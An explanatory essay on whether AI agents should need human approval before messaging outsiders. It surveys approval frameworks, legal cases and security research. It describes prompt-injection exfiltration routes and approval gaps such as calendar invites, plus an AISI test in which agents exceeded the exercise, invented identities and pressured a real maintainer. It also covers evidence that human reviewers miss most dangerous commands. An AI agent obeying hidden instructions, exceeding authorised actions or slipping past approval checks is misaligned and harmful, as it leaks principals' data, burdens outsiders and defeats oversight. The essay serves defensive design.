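# Should AI agents need human approval for every message they send to outsiders?

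## What counts as outbound communication and what approval means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts on other software. It might search a mailbox, update a customer record, book a meeting or send an email. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents can now write to people outside the system they run in without anyone reading the text first, and one proposed remedy is to require a person to approve every such message. People who support that proposal may still disagree about which actions count as messages to outsiders, and about what a person has agreed to by clicking "approve".

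### One email, from instruction to sending

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent to ask a supplier whether the March delivery can come a week early. The agent searches the manager's mailbox for the order, reads the last few messages and drafts an email, but it hasn't sent anything yet. A language model only produces text, so to act it has to produce a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a schema describing it. The call to send the supplier email would name an email tool and fill in a recipient, a subject and a body.

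Approval happens after the agent calls a tool and before the tool runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the sequence for developers who build agents with the company's software kit. When a call needs review, the program records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the request, the program resumes the same run where it stopped. This can happen much later, because the developer can store the saved state. If the person approved the request, the tool runs and sends the supplier the email.

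The manager had already told the agent to write to the supplier. That instruction authorised a message and a recipient, but not the wording. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on training safeguard models to select and apply written policies, includes a sample policy for external messages that treats these separately. For any transmission outside the organisation, the user must clearly authorise both the sending and the recipient, which an instruction can do. High-impact messages also need confirmation of the final content, which nobody can give before a draft exists. Approval of outbound messages normally means this confirmation of the final content.

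One approval can also cover more than one message. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and some of the proposals offer phone-style choices such as "always", "once" and "never". If the user chooses "always", the agent sends later emails without asking again. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause an agent for a human decision, and most of them do so separately for each command or call.

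A logged click may be weak evidence that a person approved a message. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out what an auditor would need to confirm the sentence "a person approves every external email." In a case constructed for teaching, a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms something in the chat window. The log shows a confirmation under that user's account, but the server that issues the firm's permissions holds no grant for that recipient and attachment. Under the example's policy, an approval counts only if a signed-in person agreed beforehand to a grant naming the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attached file. A person can approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao concedes that no record can establish what the approver understood.

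### Levels of autonomy

Approval is one of several ways to divide work between a person and an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes five levels by the user's role. An operator plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone, because something has failed, a password is missing or a consequential action needs approval. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

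Their running example is a research report, but the supplier email also shows how the roles differ. An operator writes the email and may accept a phrase the agent suggests. A collaborator edits the agent's draft directly. The agent might ask a consultant whether to mention the penalty clause, then write the email itself. An approver sees the finished email and decides whether it can be sent. An observer finds the email in the log after it has been sent.

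*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an approver level at which the user can list, before the task starts, the actions that require approval. Much of the dispute about outbound messages is about what belongs on that list, and whether it should by default include every way of contacting an outsider. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to ask, since it may be hard to determine which actions are consequential. They also insist that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before each action, so better models do not by themselves settle how much an agent should do without asking.

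*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five of these levels to sort agents by risk. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adapts them into four. In its most restrictive arrangement, a person reviews and approves every action the agent takes. In a less restrictive one, the agent works alone and turns to a person only when something fails or a step is critical, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set sum. A rule that requires approval for every outbound message and nothing else fits neither arrangement, because the agent could reorganise a thousand internal files without approval but would need it to thank a supplier.

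Amazon's cloud business, AWS, classifies individual actions rather than whole working relationships. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* puts low-risk, reversible actions in an autonomous tier. Medium-risk actions go in a notify tier, where they run and the operator is aware of them. High-risk or irreversible actions go in an approve tier, where each needs a person's explicit consent. AWS wants the person reviewing such an action to see a description of it, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run so far.

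This scheme does not make clear where an ordinary email belongs. Nobody can reliably take an email back, so a literal reading of "irreversible" would put every email in the approve tier, including a thank-you note. Yet AWS also lists uniform oversight regardless of risk as a mistake to avoid. Risk and reversibility both support requiring approval to delete a database, but they conflict on routine correspondence, which is low-risk but hard to reverse.

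### Outside of what?

Whether a message is "external" or "outbound" depends on where the boundary is drawn, and at least three boundaries are in use. One encloses the deploying system, meaning the agent, its tools and the people it was set up to work with. Another encloses the organisation. The narrowest encloses only the user, so a message to anyone else counts as outbound.

The purchasing manager's department might run its agent in a shared workspace where every member can give it tasks and read its output.

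| Recipient of the message | Outside the deploying system? | Outside the organisation? | Someone other than the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | No | No | No |
| A colleague in the purchasing workspace | No | No | Yes |
| A colleague in the legal department, with no access to the workspace | Yes | No | Yes |
| A consultant from another firm, with an account in the workspace | No | Yes | Yes |
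| The supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three boundaries give the same result for the supplier. A message to the colleague in legal needs approval under two of them but is sent without it under the third. The consultant's row shows that the organisation and the deploying system can overlap without either containing the other.

For this proposal, outbound communication is any agent action that puts information in front of a person, organisation or other software agent outside the deploying system, whichever tool the agent uses. This wide definition includes the colleague in legal. Many written policies are narrower. Zhao's example covers only emails with attachments to addresses outside the firm's domain, and the sample policy in *RePolicy* concerns transmission outside the organisation. Requiring approval for "every external email" may therefore cause far fewer interruptions than requiring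 it for every outbound message.

A mail server can check a domain name, but the domain can be a misleading guide to who is an outsider. *RePolicy* describes an incident in which a user asks the agent to help "my colleague" get access to a test database, and the agent emails the database credentials to a contractor at an outside address. The user thought of the contractor as a colleague, but a domain check would have classed the contractor as an outsider. It is just as easy to imagine the opposite error, in which a contractor with a company address passes for staff.

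In a blog post on tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a technical standard, note that the meaning of "external" depends on where a tool's software is installed. The boundary is the company's network in one setup and a single computer in another.

### Actions that communicate without being called "send"

An agent can give outsiders a lot of information without using email. Adding an outsider to a calendar event sends them an invitation. Sharing a file or its folder lets the recipient read the file. Anyone can read a comment on a public page or a code contribution to a public repository, including the message the agent writes to explain the change. Whoever runs a website receives anything the agent enters in its forms or uploads to it.

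Security researchers have catalogued some of these routes because attackers use them. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists emails, new or edited documents, updates to customer records and generated images as ways for data to leave through an agent's tools. The data can be in the inputs of a tool call that looks legitimate. The agent instructions in *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in simulated workspaces, also cover file sharing. They require agents to read each document before giving outsiders access to it, and they favor view-only access.

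Messages to other agents are easy to overlook because they look internal. As IMDA explains, one agent can call another as a tool, and agents can communicate with each other through a protocol called Agent2Agent. If the second agent belongs to the supplier, a question sent to it about a delivery reaches an outside party just as an email would.

### Rules about tools and rules about capabilities

The simplest way to require approval is to attach the requirement to a tool, so that every email an agent writes, for example, waits for consent before the email tool sends it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, shows how such a rule fails. A firm requires approval for sending external email, but its agent also has a tool for scheduling meetings. When the agent adds an outside participant to a meeting, the calendar sends that person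 an invitation containing the meeting details. No approval request appears because the rule covers only the email tool. Tallam calls this approval evasion, though it can happen during ordinary scheduling, without the agent trying to evade anything.

Calendars have also leaked information in practice. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) reports that researchers found a way to expose private meeting details through an event that Google's assistant Gemini wrote.

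To remedy this, Tallam bases the rule on what an action does. The policy requires approval for any action that needs the capability "transmit-external". Emailing an outsider needs it, and so does scheduling a meeting with an outside participant, because the invitation sends details outside. When the agent proposes either, the system suspends the run and sends the request to a person. The rule covers a new messaging tool as soon as someone records that it can transmit externally.

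That last step is difficult because someone has to work out when each tool transmits, and the answer often depends on the details of the call. A calendar invitation between two colleagues stays inside the firm, but adding an outsider's address makes it an outbound message. The rule therefore has to cover the inputs as well as the tool. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to cover. IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a browser, without any specially defined tool, so the call that posts a public comment may look like any other mouse click.

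Existing tool labels are too coarse to identify outbound messages. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool carry four yes-or-no hints, one of which marks it as interacting with an "open world" of external entities, whether it reads from them or sends to them. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales-software company Outreach, marks all of the company's tools as open-world because they reach its servers. An approval rule based only on that hint would require approval for every lookup. The hints are also unverified. The protocol's maintainers warn that a tool's provider can mislabel it, and they recommend network controls or isolation when data must be guaranteed not to leave.

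The case for capability rules thus rests on their coverage, and it is convincing for the calendar example. Tallam's walkthrough only describes a design, though. The accompanying tests cover the policy engine's own logic, and a trial against a live agent benchmark is still to come. How often real tools would carry the right label is unknown.

### Defaults and requirements

"Every outbound message needs approval" can be a default, which holds until someone changes it, or a fixed requirement, which holds even if the person using the agent dislikes it. It therefore matters who can change which rules.

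*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agent works freely inside the user's project and asks before making riskier changes elsewhere. Users can turn off confirmation for routine commands, but the agent still asks before submitting a workflow. At the "autopilot" level, however, the agent acts without confirmation, so the approval requirement depends on who is allowed to select that level.

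Developers, administrators and users can each control when an agent needs approval. With OpenAI's kit, the developer writes the approval requirement into the tool's definition, and users have no say unless the developer gives them one. An administrator who follows AWS's advice encodes the tiers as policies at a gateway that checks each action before the agent can execute it. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level permissions, which are the same for all users, from user-level permissions, and argue for more user-level ones because people's needs differ. In their tests in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to turn this off.

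The Model Context Protocol specification recommends keeping a human in the loop but does not require any particular way for users to interact with tools. A product can therefore follow the protocol without asking anyone for approval.

Defaults also complicate later claims about what happened, because they can change. If a firm relaxed its setting on 15 March, "a person approves every external email" may be true only for the first half of that month. Zhao therefore requires such a claim to name the policy version and the period it covers.

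### The three policies to compare

Under blanket approval, a person must by default approve each outbound message before the agent sends it. This leaves open who may relax the default. The requirement is much weaker if any user can switch it off than if only an administrator can.

Under graded approval, a person must approve a message only when its recipient, content or *persistence* (how long it stays available and how hard it is to withdraw) makes it risky. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to build this. The system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that permit low-risk actions, and sends whatever neither set covers to a human. How well this works depends on the rules. In a code sample from OpenAI, an email tool asks for approval only if the subject line contains the word "spam". The sample is meant to show the syntax,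 but as a policy it would let an agent leak a contract without approval as long as the subject line didn't contain that word.

In automatic checking, a separate model, rather than a person, allows or blocks the action before it runs. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that users write in plain language with human approval of each action and with automated review. It measures whether the agent completes the required actions, whether overreach is blocked, how many prompts users face and how much time they spend.

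In practice the policies mix. AWS, for instance, puts an automatic filter in front of its human reviewers so that they see only the ambiguous cases. It still helps to consider the policies separately because they fail in different places. If the system recognises an action as outbound, a bad message gets out only when the reviewer, a person under blanket approval or a model under automatic checking, lets it through. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that either kind of reviewer stops. Graded approval adds misgrading, where a rule classifies a risky message as routine and no reviewer sees it. Graded approval can still let fewer bad messages through than blanket approval if people who receive fewer requests read them more carefully.

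## The case for approving every outbound message

If an agent files a document in the wrong folder, someone can move it back. If it emails the document to the wrong supplier, nobody can make the supplier forget the contents. The case for blanket approval builds on that difference:

1. Nobody can withdraw what a recipient has learned.
2. Recipients act on what they read, sometimes the same day.
3. A message can commit the principal to something, whether or not the principal has read it.
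4. The harm can fall on people who never agreed to deal with an agent.
5. Checking a message before it goes out costs less than repairing the damage afterwards.

Supporters conclude that a person should approve every outbound message. The claim about cost is the easiest to dispute because it depends on how often messages are wrong and how much damage a wrong one does.

### What a recipient has learned

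Suppose the purchasing manager's agent asks the supplier for an earlier delivery and explains that the factory will run out of parts in ten days. The statement is true, and the agent found it in the manager's mailbox, but now the supplier knows it can charge extra for the earlier date. A second email asking the supplier to ignore the first would probably make things worse. Even if the mail system lets the manager delete the message from the supplier's inbox, the supplier will still know about the shortage.

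The same problem arises in the law of mistaken transactions. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. In some circumstances it lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's software cancel the transaction, but only if the individual hasn't benefited from what the company supplied. According to the Act's official comments, this condition may be impossible to meet when the company supplied information, because having had access to the information is a benefit even if the individual returns the file. The rule concerns cancelled purchases, but the same reasoning applies to leaks, since a competitor who returns a confidential price list has already read it.

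Recipients may also act before anyone notices a mistake. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how quickly this can happen. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto that day for C$794.98, and a return flight five days later for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee admitted the following February that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but by then Moffatt had taken both flights and the mistake could only be put right with money.

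### How a message can bind its principal

A clerk who places orders on company letterhead can commit the company even if the manager has privately forbidden it. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a company must honour a deal if its own conduct led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. A company that gives an AI agent a company email address and lets it negotiate with suppliers creates much the same impression. But courts developed the doctrine for human agents, and how far it extends to software is unsettled.

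US law on electronic transactions largely avoids that question by treating the software as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* gives the example of a computer that issues a purchase order when stock falls to a set level. The order counts as the act of the computer's owner. Section 14 applies the same principle to contracts, whether software deals with other software or with a person. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did.

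If the purchasing agent orders 500 units when the manager wanted 50, and the supplier's ordering system accepts, the two firms may have a contract that nobody at either firm has read. The Act can let an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software escape the contract if the software offered no chance to correct the error, but it has no similar provision for a firm whose own software made the error. The buyer has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake, unless the two firms had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it.

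The Act covers only business, commercial and governmental transactions, so it doesn't apply to an email that insults a stranger or leaks a file. Its drafters also had in mind software that follows preset programming. They foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

Moffatt won on a different ground, negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a contract with the chatbot or a theory of its authority. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada was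 liable even though the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) regards the decision as an incremental step. He explains that earlier cases had dealt with pre-programmed tools, and that in one of them a US court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had issued. The ruling has modest weight as precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that did produce its terms might do better.

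A Chinese court later reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI application about a university, and the application invented a campus. When Liang objected, it promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. The court rejected the claim in January 2026. The news site Sixth Tone reports that, in the court's view, an AI system can't make legally binding expressions of intent by itself, and the developer hadn't authorised this one to make any on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

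The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different legal systems and concern different facts. Liang sued the maker of a general-purpose application over a promise unrelated to the application's function. Air Canada had deployed its chatbot to answer customers' questions about the airline. A firm that tells an agent to negotiate with suppliers by email looks much more like Air Canada, because it has authorised the agent to write on its behalf, so the reasoning in the Hangzhou ruling would probably not help it.

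The Air Canada case suggests that "nobody here read it" is a poor defence, but the law doesn't necessarily require a person to read every message. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a company might show such care by testing the chatbot against its own policies. Approval also doesn't make a bad offer any less binding, because a company that approves an offer has made it. Approval helps only when the approver notices the problem and stops the message.

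### Ordinary mistakes

An agent can do damage through clumsiness. According to a report from July 2026, ChatGPT asked three lawyers for quotes in a single email thread. Each lawyer could see who else was bidding, and a reply to everyone would reveal one lawyer's price to the other two. The wording of the email may have been fine, but a person glancing at the address line would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem with the recipients. After the email was sent, the client could apologise or start again with three different lawyers.

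A better-documented case comes from Trent Gillespie, who runs an AI consulting firm. In AI SPRINT's *ChatGPT Agent Deep Dive*, a newsletter post written shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Gillespie describes building a harmless imitation of a phishing page. The page gave directions to find Gillespie's card details in Gmail and email them to Gillespie, who told ChatGPT's agent to follow them. The agent asked Gillespie to log in, warned that Gmail was a sensitive system and advised watching its work. Then it found the card details and drafted the email. But it misread a G in the address as a Q and sent the details to a stranger before Gillespie could step in.

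This is one person's account, and its author sells advice on using AI safely, including advice to require review of outbound messages. But it is also specific and rather embarrassing for the person telling it. Gillespie was supervising the agent as it worked, as the agent had advised, and was still too slow to stop it. Unlike supervision, an approval step makes the agent wait. It is less certain that Gillespie would have spotted one wrong letter in a familiar address.

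A more dramatic story from September 2026 deserves less weight. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) traces it to screenshots from a Reddit discussion, which Katie Miller shared on X on 20 September in a post that drew more than 8.2 million views. In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to tell a user that it had searched a connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI, although the user hadn't asked it to. No independent evidence confirms that any email was sent. Chatbots sometimes describe actions they never took, so ChatGPT's own description is weak evidence. A copy in the account's sent folder or a log of the tool call would be much stronger evidence.

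If the story about the email to the FBI were true, it would be a different sort of failure, because nobody would have requested that email. In the other two cases, the agent bungled a message that someone had requested. The client wanted to write to the lawyers, and Gillespie wanted an email containing card details. Requiring approval for every message covers both sorts of failure, which is one of its attractions. These stories don't show how often agents fail, because nobody has compared them with the number of emails that agents sent without trouble over the same months.

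### People who never agreed to deal with an agent

When an agent sends messages without approval, outsiders bear some of the risk without having chosen to, and often without knowing that the sender is an agent. A purchasing manager who accepts an occasional embarrassment in exchange for faster correspondence can't make that choice for a stranger who is emailed someone else's card details.

The most serious documented example comes from a safety test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some targeted real people and organisations. Most came from a single agent's long effort to get malicious code into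 an open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented identities to pressure one of them, and sent messages and files to others. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports.

The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so 10 in 122 should not be read as the rate at which office agents harass strangers. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they could do so. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. It is unclear whether the agent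 in the most serious case knew it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes the technical report's admission of this and finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions.

Researchers disagree about how significant the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously because agents from several developers have now chosen methods their operators hadn't authorised. Both can be right about outbound communication, since the test conditions made the behaviour much more likely and the people on the receiving end had no say in those conditions.

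The incident also shows that an approval rule may cover very little. A rule attached to an email tool would not have contained these agents, which had open internet access and used a public code-hosting site and a file-transfer service as well as email. Even Tallam's capability rule works only if the system can recognise external transmissions made through a general web connection. Before a person can approve every outbound message, the other routes therefore have to be closed or monitored. AISI is doing roughly that by adding fine-grained network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, but it hasn't proposed that a person approve each message.

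### Hidden instructions and a way out

An attacker can also use an agent's outbound messages to harm the person it works for. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish that person's instructions from anyone else's. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read.

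Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that three capabilities make an agent dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The purchasing agent has all three. Suppose a stranger emails the manager what looks like a sales pitch, with a line asking any AI assistant to forward the firm's supplier contracts to an outside address. The agent reads the pitch while looking for the March order. It can open the contracts, because it needs them for its work, and it can send email. If the firm takes away any one of the three capabilities, the theft fails. An agent that can't send anything might still obey the stranger and collect the contracts, but they would stay inside the firm. Sending is the last step, so a check at that point works even when every earlier defence has failed.

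The security firm Radware found this weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the flaw could have let attackers extract data from users' Gmail accounts and that OpenAI fixed it in September 2025. The attack relied on prompts hidden in emails and needed no action from the user, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry describes the flaw as a potential harm, not a known theft.

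Willison points out that an agent can pass on stolen data by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click, because whoever runs the server can read whatever the agent has written into the address. On a wide definition of outbound communication, these requests count too. If a firm requires approval for every email but lets the agent open any web address, an attacker can still get data out. If it also requires approval for every web request, the agent can hardly look anything up.

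Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same analysis into a rule for designers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent shouldn't work autonomously if its task requires reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and communicating with outsiders. Such an agent needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, a spam message tricks an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot into forwarding the user's inbox. The designer can prevent this by letting Email-Bot read mail only from trustworthy senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by having a person validate any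 draft that isn't addressed to a trusted recipient.

For agents that handle email, this comes close to blanket approval. An assistant that can't read mail from strangers or can't see private data is of limited use, so most designers will restrict what it sends instead. But the Rule of Two lets an agent reply to anyone without approval if it has no private data to steal, such as one that answers public enquiries using only a published price list. The rule also deals only with serious attacks. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats it doesn't cover, so an assistant that satisfies the rule could still put three lawyers in one thread. As newer models get better at resisting hidden instructions, the case for approval based on attacks will weaken, but the risk of mistakes will remain a reason for it.

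### Does every message need a check?

Checking a bad message before it goes out nearly always takes less work than cleaning up afterward. Someone who knew the policy could have checked Air Canada's reply about bereavement fares in a minute. Cleaning up can take weeks even when nobody gets hurt. After its incident, AISI stopped the related evaluations and reviewed all 122 runs. It also helped GitHub remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, and began auditing past tests.

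But blanket approval also makes someone read the good messages, and the comparison has to include them. Let *p* be the chance that a message is bad and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. Let *H* be the loss if a bad message goes out, including the cost of repair, and *r* the cost of one review, including the delay. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *r*.

Suppose for illustration that a review costs one dollar and the reviewer catches half of all bad replies. If *H* is the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay, reviewing is worthwhile when more than about one reply in 400 contains a mistake of that size. For a thank-you note to a supplier, the worst plausible outcome is an awkwardness worth perhaps 20 dollars, so the agent would have to botch more than one note in ten before reviewing made sense. The note is just as irreversible as the chatbot's reply, but irreversibility means that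 *H* can't be reduced much after sending, not that *H* is large.

One good reply from supporters of blanket approval is that the principal will underestimate *H*. Air Canada paid because Moffatt pursued the claim for over a year, and many customers would have given up. Other harms fall on outsiders rather than the principal, such as the stranger who receives card details or the maintainer who has to fend off an agent. This is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the principal. It means that more messages deserve a check, but not all of them, because a thank-you note hardly burdens anyone.

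The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that exempting harmless messages requires knowing which ones they are, and often the only way to find out is to read them. A request for a quote is a very routine message. A program that sorted messages by content might well have approved the email to the three lawyers, since nothing in the text was alarming. It could also miss the purchasing agent's remark about running out of parts, because only a reader who knows how the firm negotiates would see the harm in it. Blanket approval may be worthwhile if such mistakes are common and harmful, even though most reviews achieve nothing, but not if rules about recipients and content catch nearly all the harmful messages. The argument from irreversibility can't settle this, because the answer depends on how well the rules work.

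### Does the checker have to be a person?

Some messages clearly need a check before they reach an outsider, but the argument so far doesn't establish that a human must do it. The cases differ in what the check would have had to catch.

| Case | What a reviewer would have had to notice | What software could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Three lawyers in one thread | Recipients who shouldn't see each other | Ask before putting unrelated outsiders in one email |
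| Card details to a mistyped address | One wrong letter, or the card details themselves | Compare the address with the account's own; block card numbers |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A conflict with the airline's policy page | Compare the answer with the policy page |
| Forwarding an inbox on a stranger's instructions | An unfamiliar recipient and private contents | Allow only trusted recipients |
| Agents in the AISI test | Contact with real people outside the exercise | Restrict which sites the agent can reach |

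Software is better than a person at catching the mistyped address, because a person may well read a nearly correct version of a familiar address as correct, while a program comparing the two never overlooks a Q. Moffatt's case is less clear-cut. A second model could compare the chatbot's answer with the policy page, but it might also make mistakes. A person would need to know the policy and read each reply while the customer waited.

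Willison is sceptical of automatic defences, at least against deliberate attacks. Vendors advertise products that catch 95 per cent of prompt injections, but Willison argues that 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless different ways. This is a strong objection to relying on software that tries to recognise attacks. It is a weaker objection to a fixed list of permitted recipients, which blocks an unknown address however persuasive the hidden instruction is. Human reviewers would also have to catch more than 95 per cent of attacks to meet Willison's standard, and Meta cautions that users may blindly confirm warnings.

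The recipient of a message can sometimes check it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* encourages companies to build a confirmation step into their ordering software, so that a customer who typed 1,000 instead of 100 sees the number again before the order goes through. An agent could similarly mark an offer as provisional until both sides confirm it. This would help with mistaken commitments but not with leaks, because the harm is done when the recipient reads the message.

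People know things that nobody has written down, and that knowledge is hard to replace. For example, a manager might know that a supplier drives a hard bargain and that the company's stock position should stay private. There may be no rule about this, and the agent may have no way of finding out. If someone who knows the relationship reads the message before it goes out, they could catch a sentence that reveals the stock position in a few seconds.

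Accountability is a weaker reason to require human approval, because people can take responsibility for a message without reading it first. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that humans create agents and give them their tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that". Few would disagree. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's answer even though no one at the airline had approved it.

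## How well people review what agents ask them to approve

Requiring approval for every message protects outsiders only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with a bad one. Much of the evidence on whether people notice problems comes from software development, where an agent may ask its user to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day. Studies of people reviewing messages are smaller, and most involve doctors.

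### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. For subscribers on several plans, the company replaced those requests with an automatic check in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

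The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. Willison points out that the check would still have missed 11 per cent. Human review would have done little to close that gap, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

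Testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many requests "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

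There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to email. Anthropic designed the test and sells the product that did well in it. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they lost nothing by making a mistake. Anthropic also gives no figure from this test for harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Commands are also harder to read than emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Someone reviewing an email can at least see its whole text. The experiment shows that human review can fail almost completely under some conditions, but reviewers may do better with office correspondence.

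### What people do with approval requests

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent and calls human approval a formality. The approval rate alone can't show that approval is a formality, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless.

The same product's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. A plan explains in ordinary language the steps Claude would take to do a task. Users may reject a plan only because they want the task done differently, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. A draft email is more like a plan than a command, because it is in ordinary language and most people care how their emails sound. This is the best reason in Anthropic's data to expect people to review messages better than they review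 commands.

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5 per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62 per cent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

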